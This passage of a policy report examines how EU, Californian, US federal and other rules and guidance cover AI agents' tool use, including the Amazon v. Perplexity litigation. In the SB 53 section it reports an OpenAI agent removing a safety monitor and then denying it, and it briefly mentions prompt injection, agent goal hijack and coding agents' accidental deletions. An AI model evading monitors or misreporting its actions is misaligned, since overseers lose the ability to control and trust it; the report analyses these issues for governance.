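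Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell businesses that build on a model how it interacts with "hardware or software that is not part of the model itself". That would include tool calls, but a guide to connecting a mail tool could meet this duty without explaining whether the developer's own assistant asks before sending an email. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* notes that the Act exempts many open-weight models from the documentation duties, though not the most advanced ones.

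Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

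The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. Chan (2026) notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, that the Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

### How far the Code reaches tools

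The safety chapter applies to developers of models "and not AI systems", but signatories agree that their risk assessments should consider "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as they can foresee it. This software includes the scaffold, which can make a model more or less dangerous.

Before a signatory releases a model, it must normally send the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains test results, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must update the report if its case that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. The Code gives "access to additional tools" as one example of a reason to update. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether a new tool requires an update. Giving a chat model a command line might well require one, but adding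 a connector that tracks parcels presumably wouldn't.

The AI Office can also ask how a model fits into larger systems, but a signatory has to describe this only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". For example, OpenAI could explain ChatGPT's scaffold in detail but might know very little about a travel company's agent that uses the same model.

Each Model Report must include the system prompt and a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. The Code doesn't make clear which system prompt it means, since one model can have different prompts in an app and an API. Chan argues that signatories should provide the prompts for all their own products that use the model. If the AI Office agrees, it would probably learn which built-in tools each product offers, because scaffolds commonly list their tools in the system prompt. It wouldn't receive the prompts that other businesses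 write.

Chan also thinks the specification should explain what a model does when outside data conflicts with the user's instructions, as in prompt injection. OpenAI's rule that tool output has no authority already covers this. If Chan's reading is right, a company without a published rule on this would have to write one for the regulator.

The public may not receive any of this. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. If a developer reported safety tests in full to the AI Office but published nothing about them, the AI Agent Index would record "None found".

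But even the AI Office may know little about everyday tool safety. The Code concentrates on large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. A Model Report could cover all of these thoroughly and still omit how often hidden instructions cause an email assistant to leak a message.

Incident reports may fill some of this gap. A signatory has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health or property, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If an agent leaked thousands of private emails, the leak might fall into one of these categories. EchoLeak probably wouldn't have, because Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

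The Code also usually requires signatories to let an adequate number of independent evaluators test their most capable models free of charge, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. The access covers only the model, so an evaluator who wanted to study approval gates would still have to use the product like anyone else.

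Two other EU rules apply to products. The AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This could affect an agent that writes to strangers. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. This duty probably applies to commercial desktop apps and browser extensions, and so to parts of many scaffolds. It probably doesn't apply to flaws that researchers have only demonstrated.

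### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires more public disclosure. It covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. For each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and summaries of their risk assessments.

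SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model would need tools to do that, so a developer can hardly assess the risk without considering them. But the law doesn't require the developer to publish which tools a product has, whether it uses a sandbox or which actions need approval. Anthropic could make auto mode the default in Claude Code without mentioning it in a transparency report, as long as its framework didn't depend on manual approval.

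Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

A critical incident can occur when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The incident in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and later denied it might qualify, depending on how much risk it created. If another company had a similar incident and reported it only to the state, the public might learn of it only through an anonymised summary.

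### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case. The company can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

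In an early dispute over SB 53, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, Fortune reported in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A legal duty to follow a framework is much weaker if the company can plausibly choose between two readings of it.

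This duty doesn't cover OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's five principles for agents, which are separate from the companies' frameworks. But a false statement about a product can break consumer-protection law even if no AI law required the company to make it. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption for video meetings while keeping keys that could let it access the meetings. The settlement required Zoom to set up a security programme with regular outside assessments.

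The same reasoning could apply to claims about tools. GitHub's promise about pinned plugins could support such a case more easily than Anthropic's stated aim of keeping humans in control, because the promise is more precise. This gives companies a reason to keep their principles vague. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

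A customer can also write a principle into a contract. A hospital might require its supplier to keep approval switched on for outgoing messages and give notice before changing any default. If the supplier changed a default without notice, the hospital could sue for breach of contract. Individual users rarely have the power to negotiate such terms, and outsiders may never learn of them.

In Europe, a voluntary document such as OpenAI's Model Spec can become part of a regulatory filing. If OpenAI uses it as the specification in its Model Report, the AI Office can compare it with the company's tests and safeguards. OpenAI might then have to explain serious departures from the Model Spec, though not every departure would be illegal. Chan suggests that the regulator also look at advertisements and at system prompts that outsiders have extracted, in case a company has left something out.

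### Official guidance on agents

Governments have also begun to write guidance specifically about agents, but none of it requires developers to publish anything. Anthropic's submission of March 9, 2026, discussed earlier, responded to a request for information on "Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents" from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic's complaint that existing standards don't cover agents that do harm within their permissions applies to NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. The guide defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and all seven of its examples begin with "an attacker". If an agent with no access to the personnel system worked out employees' salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it was allowed to read, it would arguably have stayed within its authority, and the company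 might not record an incident. A reporting rule that used NIST's definition would not cover the accidental deletions that Tang and colleagues found in coding logs.

The shared definitions and tests that Anthropic wants would probably burden developers less than detailed requirements would. NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Such standards would be voluntary, but a law or contract could later refer to them.

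Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations that deploy agents to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, decide when a person must approve an action, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. Unlike SB 53 and the EU Code, it deals directly with the scaffold. It is voluntary and mostly covers what organisations should do rather than what they should publish.

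Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand have issued joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access.

Industry groups have also written standards. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list begins with *agent goal hijack*, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, and *tool misuse*, in which an agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way. It also includes excessive privileges, compromised third-party components, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory. A buyer could ask several developers what they do about each risk and compare their answers. But the list sets no minimum standard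 for defences, so a developer that claims to "address" all ten risks may still have weak ones.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

US courts have started to consider whether an agent must identify itself to a website. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to include a name in Comet's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

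A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the account holders had agreed. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it the following week (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

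On August 4 the appeals court overturned the injunction, in a ruling that depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, while the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking law. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for simply using an AI browser.

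The ruling is narrow, and the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Ropes & Gray warn that a product whose own servers contact a website might be treated differently. ChatGPT's cloud browser works that way, while Claude in Chrome, like Comet, runs in the user's browser. A developer's liability could therefore depend on where the browser runs.

The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the hacking law but later won its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

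The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. An error about those servers could matter because the August ruling relied on the finding that they never contacted Amazon directly.

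Amazon had meanwhile begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon evidently detected at least some of Muse's visits without Meta's help, but a smaller shop might not be able to. Signed requests would help, but the August ruling doesn't require them.

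### Bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Likely effect on tools |
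|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations could cover tool use, but no federal standard would require a particular safeguard |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator could examine tool use before release; tools added later might escape review |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Developers could have to pay for harm that an agent does to outsiders |

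The SAFE AI Act would probably affect tool use the most. If an assistant mistakenly forwarded a stranger's private messages, the stranger might have a claim against the model's developer, even without a contract. Courts would still have to decide how to treat cases where another company built the scaffold and left out the approval gate. Government evaluators inside the developer could also examine logs and internal tests that outsiders can't see. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they wouldn't apply before mid-2028 even if Congress passed them as soon as it convened in January.
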